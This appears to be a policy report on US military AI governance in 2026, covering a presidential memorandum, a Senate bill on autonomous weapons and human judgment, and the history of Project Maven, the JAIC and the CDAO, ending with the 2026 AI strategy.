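On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed an order to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gives the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. These updates and reviews are meant to keep up with AI's capabilities and ensure that the systems respect the chain of command. DefenseScoop reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) that the order also reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements.

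The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon's directives website carries the January 2023 text, so if officials have finished a revision, they have not posted it there. The defence act for 2024 requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

An annual review is reasonable for a policy that went more than ten years between its first two versions. It could strengthen or weaken oversight, depending on the revisions. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing, fielded weapons faster or restricted operators' judgment. Gallego (2026) was worried about American and allied troops as well as civilians, and the Patriot accidents suggest this concern is fair.

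The order's passage on accountability keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for protecting the privacy and civil liberties of Americans. It does not address a commander's responsibility for a mistaken strike abroad, which continues to rest on the law of war and the directive. The summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) also lists a general demand for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Other parts of the order concern suppliers that try to limit how the government uses their products.

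### The Senate committee's framework

Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act with much more detailed rules. According to the Arms Control Association, these rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the main text. The committee also took material from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, whose Senate version is the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026).

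The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains the committee's text. It would apply to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, and it contains these main duties:

| Subject | Proposed duty | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Let operators supervise the system during a mission | "When appropriate given system design" |
| Termination | Let commanders or operators intervene or stop the use of force at every stage | The same |
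| Loss of control | Provide manual control if an enemy jams or deceives the system | The same |
| Records | Keep target-selection data, the system's decision logic and operators' actions | As far as practicable |
| Incidents | Report failures, near misses and wrongly selected targets to a central repository | Secrecy rules apply |
| Nuclear weapons | Ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate one | Another statute may provide otherwise |

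Records of target selection could be especially valuable. If they included times, investigators could see whether an officer spent ten minutes or two seconds assessing a vehicle that turned out to be a fuel lorry. They could also check how often officers rejected the software's suggestions. Existing systems may store some of this, but the bill would require enough detail for a review after an attack.

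The incident repository would follow the example of aviation, where crews report near misses so that others can learn from them. Even if nobody fired, staff would have to report any target that the software selected against the commander's intent. These reports would give developers and reviewers some of the feedback they lack in war, but they would not cover errors that nobody noticed.

The bill would also require regular tests of whether operators can identify targets by hand, and a way to report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. Verification of a weapon or AI system would expire after three years, and officials would then have to review the weapon or system again.

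Other parts of the bill are weaker than they appear. It sets out two "levels of human judgment", but defines them by how much harm a failure could do. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to life, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate or high risk. These definitions help to decide how much testing a weapon needs, but do not explain how much judgment its operator should exercise. For AI that is not a weapon, the definition of Level 2 mentions private data and damage to the mission, but not civilian deaths.

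The number of required signatures would also fall from three to one. The under secretary for research, or someone else the secretary chose, would verify each system in consultation with the vice chairman. The under secretary for policy would lose its approval power under the directive.

The Senate text's exemptions would also go further than the directive's. Under the directive, a supervised weapon that shoots down incoming missiles skips the senior review but still has to meet the rules on testing and judgment. The Senate text would exempt it from those rules too. It also exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems inconsistent with its stated coverage of AI capabilities. The Pentagon could argue that Maven falls under this exemption, so Congress would do well to settle the point in the text.

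The framework would write most of the 2020 principles into law in similar words, but it would replace the "equitable" principle's steps to minimise bias with steps to ensure accuracy. The two aims overlap in target identification, since a model that mistakes one group's vehicles for military ones more often is also inaccurate. But a high average accuracy can hide such a pattern, and testers are less likely to find it if they aren't told to look for it.

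The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) overstates the ban on lethal force. The bill forbids autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the ban's meaning depends on an old, undefined phrase. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee otherwise largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The nuclear ban is clearer, but it covers only the decision to launch or detonate. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

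### The negotiated bill of December 2026

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had drawn from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. Both chambers still had to pass this text and the president had to sign it before it became law.

The committee's announcement does not specify which rules on autonomy and AI the negotiators kept, so it does not show that the June framework became law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a section on deputy directors for the operational test office and the "availability of annual reports". The section's title suggests that Congress wants to respond to the Pentagon's removal of those reports from its website. Another section covers autonomy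 requirements for uncrewed ships.

Even the full Senate framework does not mention the directive's waiver for urgent military need, and Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether the waiver would have survived. They suggest that Congress could put the directive into law with a waiver and an expiry date of one or two years, so that outdated rules would not stay in force by default.

### Geneva and the talks with China

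Other countries have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. They did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules.

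The decision commits governments to a process but does not prohibit any weapon. Because it addresses autonomous weapons, any eventual rules may not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, which the American directive also does not cover.

Statements by the United States and China are harder to assess because some are known only from officials' accounts of private talks. The firmest is a political statement on nuclear weapons, not a treaty. According to a written account published by the White House in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting that people should keep control over the decision to use these weapons.

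Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This wording is broader and much less specific than the nuclear statement.

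The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even if the leaders agreed to exactly what Bessent described, an officer could meet the requirement by accepting a list of targets after a glance.

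## The first US military AI offices: Project Maven and the Joint AI Center

The Pentagon set up Project Maven, its first team to bring modern machine learning to troops at war, in April 2017, more than four years after Directive 3000.09 took effect. The team started with six people and worked on the backlog of drone video. Fourteen months later the Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a central office meant to spread AI through every service. Air Force General Jack Shanahan was the formal director of Maven and then the first director of the JAIC, while Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran Maven from day to day.

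### A white dot for $120,000

Maven was Cukor's idea. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, liked it but wanted a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. Kraus recounts that the model could only put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, but that was enough to impress Work.

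Work set out the project's terms in a short Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He argued that the Pentagon had to do much more with AI, and move much faster, to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries. The team's first job was to automate part of the work of watching drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. It had to organise the labelling of data, obtain algorithms and find enough computing power. It also had to fit the results, in 90-day cycles, into programmes of record, which are formally approved acquisition programmes with their own budget lines.

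The under secretary for intelligence oversaw the team, but it reported directly to Work every month, and Work wanted the first update within five days. Reporting directly to a senior official helps a small team because other offices find the team harder to ignore. Work had left office by July, but the project continued.

Maven was a small team that started with drone video, but in the memo Work also told it to consolidate all existing AI projects in defence intelligence.

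### Thirty-eight kinds of object

Allen (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that offered plenty of data, put no lives at stake and could tolerate occasional failures. Drone video seemed to fit. A team of analysts working round the clock could use only a fraction of one drone's output, and much of their work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reported that Shanahan dismissed hiring another 1,000 analysts as unrealistic.

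In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor said he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Even that might not clear the backlog. If analysts were watching a tenth of the video, tripling their output would still leave 70 percent unwatched.

The team focused on 38 classes of object. By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. Assuming one class per image, that meant an average of about 3,900 images per class in December and about 26,000 at the target, though rare objects presumably had far fewer. The team also had to build its own computing clusters, because the Pentagon's existing cloud systems were not designed for training AI.

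None of Maven's six founders was an expert in AI. They looked for that expertise in companies and universities, and for knowledge of drone video among the military's own analysts. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor said. In a traditional defence purchase, one organisation defines what the product must do, another develops it and a third produces it, each finishing before the next begins. Maven's staff and suppliers labelled data, built computers, trained models and collected analysts' comments at the same time, so they found out early when an approach was not working.

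The first algorithms reached users in December 2017, about six months after the funding arrived. Shanahan called the deployment "prototype warfare" and said the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days because the local scenery differed from the training footage.

Accounts conflict on how well Project Maven's first deployment went. Allen reported strong praise from intelligence users in the fight against Islamic State, and Trajectory Magazine also places the first deployment in the Middle East, where the software was used on video from small ScanEagle drones. Manson's book places it in Somalia and reports that the first users soon abandoned the software. These may have been different deployments. Manson's account is probably the better guide to the first months, because she carried out hundreds of interviews, whereas Allen wrote within weeks of the deployment and did not name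 the satisfied users.

The software became more useful. Kraus reports that during one live raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, and that Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. Maven kept growing even though Google, an early supplier, declined to renew its contract after employees protested. Also in 2018, Cukor began working with Palantir and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory on software to display the detections. Until then, the detections had appeared in whatever program the analysts already used for drone video.

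Maven moved so fast that some of its paperwork lagged behind. In January 2022, nearly five years after the project began, the Pentagon's inspector general recommended that Maven formalise how it monitored its contracts. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a March report on the Pentagon's AI strategies, the department had already produced standard procedures and a purchasing guide in anticipation.

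### What Cukor wanted beyond drone video

In 2017 Cukor told a public audience that AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator. Manson reports that Cukor and his backers had intended from the start to use AI to help target people and objects. The two statements are compatible, since an officer can still select a target that software has found, but Cukor's listeners could easily have concluded that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Work's memo covers intelligence and military decisions and does not mention targets.

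Cukor had served in Afghanistan in 2001, when US forces kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables. He wanted to bring intelligence directly into combat operations and to make the Pentagon value software as much as hardware. He also hoped that US forces would mistakenly kill fewer civilians, allies and fellow troops. Another aim was for defence contracts to give American AI companies a market at home, so that they would not look for customers in China. Cukor expected the whole change to take 20 years.

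One of his most controversial decisions was to push barely tested systems into real wars. He argued that troops had to use AI for it to improve and for them to learn when to trust it. Early use partly supported this argument, since analysts in the field soon noticed that the training footage for Maven's first models had not covered some of the scenery there. Early deployment was also fairly safe while the software only drew boxes that analysts could ignore. The argument is weaker when detections are used more directly in deciding whether to strike. Allen pointed out in 2017 that little is at stake when AI counts cars, but that the same video can help to decide whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked.

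### A centre for every service

The idea of a central AI office predated Maven. In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, called for a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan (not the general of the same surname) ordered the creation of the JAIC on 27 June 2018. The Pentagon already had about 600 AI projects, according to Futurism.

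The new office had to speed up the delivery of AI, spread its benefits across the department and coordinate other organisations' AI projects. It left basic research to others. Shanahan (2019) explained in *Artificial Intelligence* that its job was to take the best existing AI from companies and universities and make it useful to the armed forces.

The table compares how Project Maven and the JAIC began, using figures from Allen, GAO and the JAIC's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives* (2019).

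| | Project Maven | JAIC |
|---|---|---|
| First task | Detect objects in drone video | Speed up and coordinate AI across the department |
| First users | Drone analysts fighting one enemy | Any service, command or agency |
| Staff | Six at the start | A handful at the start, more than 60 government employees a year later |
| Early money | About $70 million | $89 million for 2019, $242.5 million for 2020 |
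| Reported to | The deputy secretary | The chief information officer, then from 2021 the deputy secretary |

The JAIC began with no money of its own and no permanent offices, and most of its 2019 funding did not arrive until March, five months into the fiscal year. Many of its first staff were officers on loan from their services for six months, which gave them barely enough time to learn the job.

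The Pentagon planned for the JAIC to take over Maven, as Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported. The JAIC listed Maven's work among its missions but never gained control of the project, which was the department's best-known AI effort. The under secretary for intelligence still oversaw Maven in early 2022, when the JAIC was about to close.

### Helicopters and wildfires first

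Besides surveillance work that included Maven, the JAIC chose three early missions: predicting mechanical faults in H-60 helicopters, helping rescuers during wildfires and floods, and detecting intruders in the Pentagon's computer networks. The office ran such national missions itself, with specialists on loan from the services. It also offered individual services money, tools and advice for their own projects.

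General Shanahan had practical reasons for these choices. "We need early, demonstrable wins," he told a Senate subcommittee (Shanahan, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). The H-60 had enough maintenance records to train a model, and the defence secretary had ordered the services to get more aircraft ready to fly. The disaster project could reuse tools from Maven, because finding a flooded road in an aerial image is much like finding a lorry in one. The mission was also inspiring and might attract partners outside the military.

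Another reason was caution. In an interview with CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre, Shanahan said the department learned from the lower-risk projects how to manage AI programmes without disrupting operations or risking lives. He added that he had no interest in using insufficiently tested technology for critical missions.

This sounds like the opposite of Cukor's approach, even though Shanahan had been Maven's director. The two approaches are consistent only if analysing drone video is not a critical mission, and Shanahan did list intelligence and surveillance among the "lower-consequence" uses. That classification was reasonable while the software counted vehicles. But surveillance software no longer belongs in the same category as helicopter maintenance once an officer can turn a detection into a target on the same screen, as in Maven Smart System.

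The results of the early missions are hard to judge. Shanahan promised the Senate subcommittee defined criteria for the helicopter project's return on investment, but he reported no results against them in his opening statement at a briefing that August. According to GAO, the JAIC demonstrated a first logistics model in February 2021. The model used old maintenance records to predict which aircraft would need unusually long repairs, but the demonstration does not show that more aircraft flew as a result.

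### What Shanahan meant by human-machine teaming

Shanahan used the term "human-machine teaming" for the broad aim that AI should "empower and augment, not replace" the people who serve. Its main value would come from better and faster decisions. He compared AI to electricity, which is useful because of what people build around it. The armed forces would therefore need to change how they operate as well as adopt new software. He also testified that they should consider the "cognitive consequences" of using AI widely, which presumably include relying on it too much.

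This aim is sensible but incomplete. Faster decisions are not always better, as the hurried reviewer in the worked example showed, and Shanahan did not say whether speed or quality should give way when they conflict. He also did not propose a way to measure whether a person and a model together did better than either alone. Cukor's goal for Maven was narrower and easier to test, because it is easy to count how much video an analyst reviews, although that count does not measure how much the analyst misses.

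### The turn to warfighting

The JAIC soon moved beyond low-risk work. In August 2019, about a year after it opened, Shanahan announced that its biggest project for 2020 would be "AI for maneuver and fires". The plans covered target development, quicker links between sensors and weapons, software for operations centres, and autonomous and swarming systems. Within months he was calling the effort "Joint Warfighting". The new list still included targeting, but autonomous ground reconnaissance had replaced swarms.

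One JAIC product was Smart Sensor, a prototype that processes video on board a drone and sends analysts only the footage in which it detects a threat. The JAIC committed about $50 million to it in 2021, nearly a fifth of its budget that year, according to GAO's February 2022 report on AI for weapon systems, *Artificial Intelligence*. This saves a lot of transmission and viewing time. But if the model misses a launcher, the analyst may never receive the footage of it, so a person is even less likely to catch the error than when Maven fails to draw a box.

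### RAND finds an office without authority

Congress asked for a study of the Pentagon's readiness for AI, and the JAIC commissioned it from the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) drew on 102 interviews with officials, companies and academics. The report concluded that the Pentagon had failed to give the JAIC the visibility, authority and resources it needed, which made it "exceedingly difficult" for the office to succeed.

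The JAIC's main weakness was its lack of authority. The services had to coordinate any AI project costing more than $15 million a year with the JAIC, but it could not direct their spending or stop a project that did not fit the department's strategy. In practice it could only list their projects, and RAND did not see how that would spread AI. It was also unclear who decided what counted as an AI project.

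Meanwhile, the services pursued separate strategies, with the Army focusing on AI for combat and the Air Force on data and infrastructure. The Air Force had made a captain one of the two leaders of its AI team, which RAND took as a sign that the service was not seriously trying to centralise the work.

Dana Deasy, the Pentagon chief information officer responsible for the JAIC, told Congress in *Department of Defense’s Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications* (2018) that the centre's coordinating role did not give it control of the services' projects or money. He expected it to gain a greater role "over time, when properly resourced". In the meantime, he hoped that the services would adopt shared tools and standards because these would be useful. The argument for this approach is that the services know their own needs, and a central office with a veto could become another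 source of delay. RAND's interviews with companies supported centralising instead. One interviewee said that centralising at the start had been essential to the company's success, and that spreading the work out too early would probably have done damage.

RAND also wanted the JAIC to have a precise objective, a five-year plan with measures of progress, and long-term funding. When the study came out in December 2019, Deasy called it a "thorough and thoughtful critique" and said the department would use it to plan a way forward, MeriTalk reported.

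Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) predicted in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, that office uses of AI would become widespread within five years of 2019, and most mission-support uses, such as Maven, in five to ten. They expected most AI built into weapons to take longer than ten years. Maven Smart System passed 100,000 users in 2026, seven years after the study, so the forecast for mission support looks accurate so far.

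### From building AI to helping others build it

Congress dealt with part of the problem in the defence act for 2021. It made the JAIC's director report directly to the deputy secretary for two years, which gave the office the kind of senior backing Maven had from its first week. It also let the JAIC sign its own contracts, but only up to a total of $75 million through 2025, little more than a quarter of the office's $278.2 million budget for 2021 alone.

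Marine General Michael Groen succeeded Shanahan in 2020. Under Groen, the JAIC moved away from building its own AI and towards providing other offices with technical services, expertise and help with purchasing. He divided the work into three phases, in which the department would first adopt AI, then integrate it and finally use it on a large scale. The central tool was the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform Shanahan had begun, where developers anywhere in the department could find data and software and test their models.

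This change of direction made sense because the JAIC could not give orders. A service that ignored its advice might still use its platform to avoid building its own. A team of a few dozen people could also never have built AI for the whole department. The shift was only partial, since the JAIC was still paying for Smart Sensor in 2021.

### 685 projects, few in use

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, delivered its final report in March 2021. It concluded that the United States was not prepared to defend itself in the AI era and should act quickly to be ready by 2025. According to GAO, the commission called the shortage of people with digital skills the government's greatest obstacle to buying, building and using AI. The commission also found the Pentagon's purchasing process too slow for such a fast-moving technology and called for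 shared computing and data.

A month later the JAIC completed the Pentagon's first inventory of AI projects. The JAIC counted 685 projects but could not determine how much they cost, because AI is usually one part of a larger programme. The inventory left out classified projects. Of the 88 major weapon systems, 17 had an AI project that GAO could clearly identify. Most of the AI for combat was still in development, and Maven's was among the few examples in use.

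Maven's head start only partly explains why it fared better than the JAIC. The JAIC took on a much harder task, for many users who had not asked for its help, while Maven had analysts in a live war who could tell its developers what was wrong. Maven also had an advantage in funding. The defence act for 2021 provided it with $250 million, nearly as much as the JAIC's whole budget that year, which had to cover work on helicopters, wildfires, health records and office tasks.

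GAO and the officials it interviewed described several obstacles that better leadership at the JAIC could not have removed by itself:

- **Data.** Each part of the department worked in isolation and seldom shared data or tools. Shanahan had said that the Pentagon had to "liberate data", and officials hoped the shared platform would do this.
- **Staff.** The Pentagon was competing with companies that had a distinct advantage in recruiting AI experts. It responded with an education strategy and new training courses.
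- **The gap between pilot and use.** Laboratories stop paying for a technology once they have demonstrated it, but the offices that buy equipment want something more mature, so promising work ends up on a shelf. Laboratory officials told GAO that they had started to meet users before a project began, as Maven had done.

In March 2022, GAO found that all nine of the department's AI strategies and plans set out goals, but only one fully described its activities, milestones and measures of performance. None fully described the money needed or the risks. RAND had made much the same complaint more than two years earlier, so Deasy's promise had led to little progress on measurement.

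GAO made seven recommendations, including that the Pentagon write complete strategies, plan how to finish the inventory, and clearly define which office does what. The Pentagon accepted all seven, but by then it was preparing to close the JAIC and hand its work to a new chief digital and AI officer.

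## Spreading AI across the US services since 2022

The JAIC never had the authority to make the services cooperate, and its successor was supposed to have more. In December 2021 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to replace the JAIC and report directly to her. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, would answer to the new office. The Pentagon's chief data officer would work with it but keep reporting through the chief information officer, as the defence act for 2020 required. The CDAO also came to run Advana, the department's biggest data-analysis platform, which began as a tool for the comptroller's office, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange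 2026* (2026).

The new office had to write AI policy, remove obstacles to sharing data and provide common infrastructure. It would also spread proven tools, continuing the JAIC's late shift from building AI to helping others use it.

### A lower rank and new powers

The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary for less than four years. On 14 August 2025 the new deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said the force would take such a move to mean "This isn't a priority", whatever the intent. A defence official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the change would not add layers of review. An official also told MeriTalk that it would create "a powerful innovation engine" by joining AI work to research.

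The Pentagon had also earlier placed the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, under the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly said that this had impeded the unit's influence, and Congress then required its director to report directly to the defence secretary. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* shows that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since aligned the unit "operationally" under Michael as well.

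Shanahan's worry is reasonable, but a reporting line is only one source of authority. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 lets the CDAO order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). With this power, the CDAO may achieve more than a higher-ranking office that has to ask the services for data, as long as Michael supports the CDAO when a service refuses.

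Cameron Stanley has led the office since early 2026. In November the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not reflect a technical advance or change existing regulations, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

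The office's redesigned website names only Stanley and principal deputy Andrew Mapes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported in August that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was the new head of the Maven Smart System programme. In November, an anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury no longer held the post, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who did. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, objected that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". His objection is reasonable, especially since the Pentagon had just spent most of the year moving responsibility for the software into that person's office.

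### Two programmes of record called Maven

In 2022 the Pentagon began to divide Project Maven. NGA took the imagery work, including the detection models. The CDAO paid for the Maven Smart System licences and managed the functions that deal with text, while the under secretary for intelligence kept some duties.

The CDAO's share arrived late. Congress had not passed a full 2023 budget on time, and the stopgap law kept spending level without funding new initiatives such as this transition. *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that Margaret Palmieri, then the deputy chief digital and AI officer, called the stopgap the only thing delaying the transition.

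Each half of Maven later had its own decision about becoming a programme of record, and people often confuse the two.

| | NGA Maven | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | Detection models for imagery | The map and targeting workflow that staff use |
| Decision | NGA made it a programme of record from 7 November 2023 | Feinberg ordered the change on 9 March 2026 |
| Timetable | Nine months of requirements, documents and approvals beforehand | Less than seven months, to the end of September 2026 |
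| Home | NGA | A CDAO programme office, possibly temporary |

Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) gives the details of the first decision. A 2024 Palantir press release probably added to the confusion by describing Project Maven as having become "a Program of Record called Maven" at NGA, which readers could easily have taken to include Palantir's own software.

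Feinberg's memo contained almost two dozen instructions, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the main ones. NGA had to hand the administration and oversight of Maven Smart System to the CDAO. Michael's office had to replace NGA as the system's authorising official, who decides whether software is secure enough to run on military networks. The department also had to move every contract for the system to an existing Army agreement. CSIS adds that NGA had to hand over oversight within 30 days.

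The memo did not abolish NGA's programme. Manson told DefenseScoop that on paper nothing seemed to change for it, but that she would check. NGA's programme can therefore produce the detections while the CDAO runs the screen that displays them. If a model starts missing launchers in snow, NGA has to retrain it, but the complaints may well reach the CDAO first.

### Money, requirements and adoption

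A programme of record has its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Before a system gains that status, it depends more on whatever money its sponsors can find each year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that Feinberg wanted "stable funding" and that every combatant command already used the Maven software.

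In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. These ceilings limit what the Pentagon may order and do not measure what it has spent. The 2027 budget request asks for $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform. CSIS does not give Maven's share. If it were half, the one-year request for Maven would be $1.15 billion, close to the five-year contract ceiling, although some of that money may go to other suppliers.

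The status also brings formal requirements for what the software must do, which testers can measure it against. Feinberg's memo promises "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. Few tests of the software have been published, so this would be an improvement if the Pentagon can find enough testers. It has halved the civilian staff of its operational test office.

Emelia Probasco, who led the CSET study of the 18th Airborne Corps, thinks the main effect is a signal to the services. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), she said the services do not properly organise training and maintenance until a system has this status. She also argued that Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure, and asked whether the new status would "squash the innovation".

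Some services acted before Feinberg signed the memo. The Army held a week of Maven lessons for instructors in late February 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes plans for a standard eight-hour course for operators. Eight hours may be enough to learn the controls, but it leaves little time to practise rejecting false detections.

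The Marine Corps went furthest, giving everyone assigned to a long list of commands access to a Maven Smart System account from 1 October 2026, on any network they were already allowed to use. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that commands must also name someone to lead the software's introduction. Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, reports that the Coast Guard also plans to adopt Maven.

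A former senior defence official raised a different concern with DefenseScoop, saying that the software now comes up with targets for people to review, but as a programme of record it could "in theory" become a command-and-control platform that does the targeting itself. The new status does not authorise this, and Stanley's public demonstration already showed people giving strike orders through the software. But if the Pentagon builds its whole command system around Maven, it could remove the human review by changing one workflow, without needing a new weapon.

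The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it met the September deadline. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the transition as something Feinberg had ordered. On 24 November, Vincent cited the order as a reason for Maven's growth but did not say that the transition was complete. The memo allowed Michael's office to adjust the timetable if a task would harm delivery to the troops, so the office may have finished only part of the work. Northern Command and Transportation Command had told DefenseScoop in the spring that they had no concerns about the move.

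### The strategy of January 2026

Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It aims to make the armed forces "AI-first", mainly through seven "pace-setting projects". The strategy (Department of War, 2026) gives each project a single leader, who must show progress every month to Feinberg and Michael. The intended users had to demonstrate a first version within six months. These requirements are a clear advance on the JAIC, because RAND and GAO had complained for years that the department's AI plans lacked milestones.

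According to the CDAO, one project gives all staff access to commercial language models, another speeds up simulations, and a third aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years". Agent Network is the project closest to targeting. The CDAO has launched it with US Indo-Pacific Command and plans to deploy "initial targeting agents" within the first year.

An agent is usually a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself. A targeting agent might search reports, compare them with detections on a map and draft a target file. An officer would then review the whole file instead of a single detection on an image. That could save hours, but the agent could make a mistake at any step, and the officer would have to go back to the sources to find it.

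Several of the strategy's rules are meant to remove delays:

- A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI down, unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.
- The department should have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.
- The CDAO had 30 days to define measures of how fast each project deploys AI, Hegseth said in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

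The board's power may be very broad, because Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 ethical principles are department policy and the board might be able to waive parts of them. Under the directive, however, only the deputy secretary can waive its senior review, and it is unclear which rule would prevail. The board cannot waive the requirements of the defence act for 2026. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, discusses that act's binding duties alongside the strategy's demand for speed, because programme managers have to satisfy both.

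### Leaders' aims and the older caution

Hegseth wrote that the services should redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when they first wrote them, according to AFCEA, a defence electronics association. The case for this is good, since Maven's first models did little for the rest of a headquarters. But some steps in the old procedures are there to catch mistakes, and designers in a hurry may mistake them for needless delays.

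Michael's aims are more about organisation and supply. He has brought the department's research and innovation bodies together. After the Pentagon relied on one company's language model on classified networks, he said it would never again depend on a single model.

Stanley wants to extend Maven's approach beyond targeting. In September he credited the software with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, and called the result "magic on the battlefield". He said the department was already very good at such tactical uses but much worse at connecting data on supplies, from the factory to the front. He wanted to fix this in preparation for wars lasting 90, 120 or 180 days.

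James Mazol, one of Michael's deputies, said computing power was a constraint. The Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres, so it has asked Congress to fund secure centres that the government would own and contractors would run. Mapes told Federal News Network that none of the AI would succeed without high-quality data.

Earlier leaders talked more about reliability. Shanahan deliberately started the JAIC on lower-risk work. Under the Biden administration, the CDAO published a toolkit for responsible AI in 2023 and guidance on testing AI in 2024. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Project Maven* states that Biden appointees at the CDAO held back AI until 2025 because of concerns about safety and reliability. Wikipedia is weak evidence of officials' motives, though the claim fits the change in tone.

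The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Hicks also wanted speed, at least for drones, and Feinberg's Maven memo calls for rigorous testing. Stanley himself led Project Maven for part of the period from late 2021 to early 2024. Drew Cukor had shown little of this caution at Maven in 2017, and the present approach looks rather like his, applied to the whole department.

The biggest change has been in how leaders measure success. Hegseth's strategy treats "cycle time and adoption rates" as decisive. Maven's users doubled between January and September 2026, which counts as a success by that standard even if many approve detections without checking them. Adoption is worth measuring because software is only useful if people use it, but the department should also report how many false targets users reject, which neither measure shows.

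### From Replicator to a drone command

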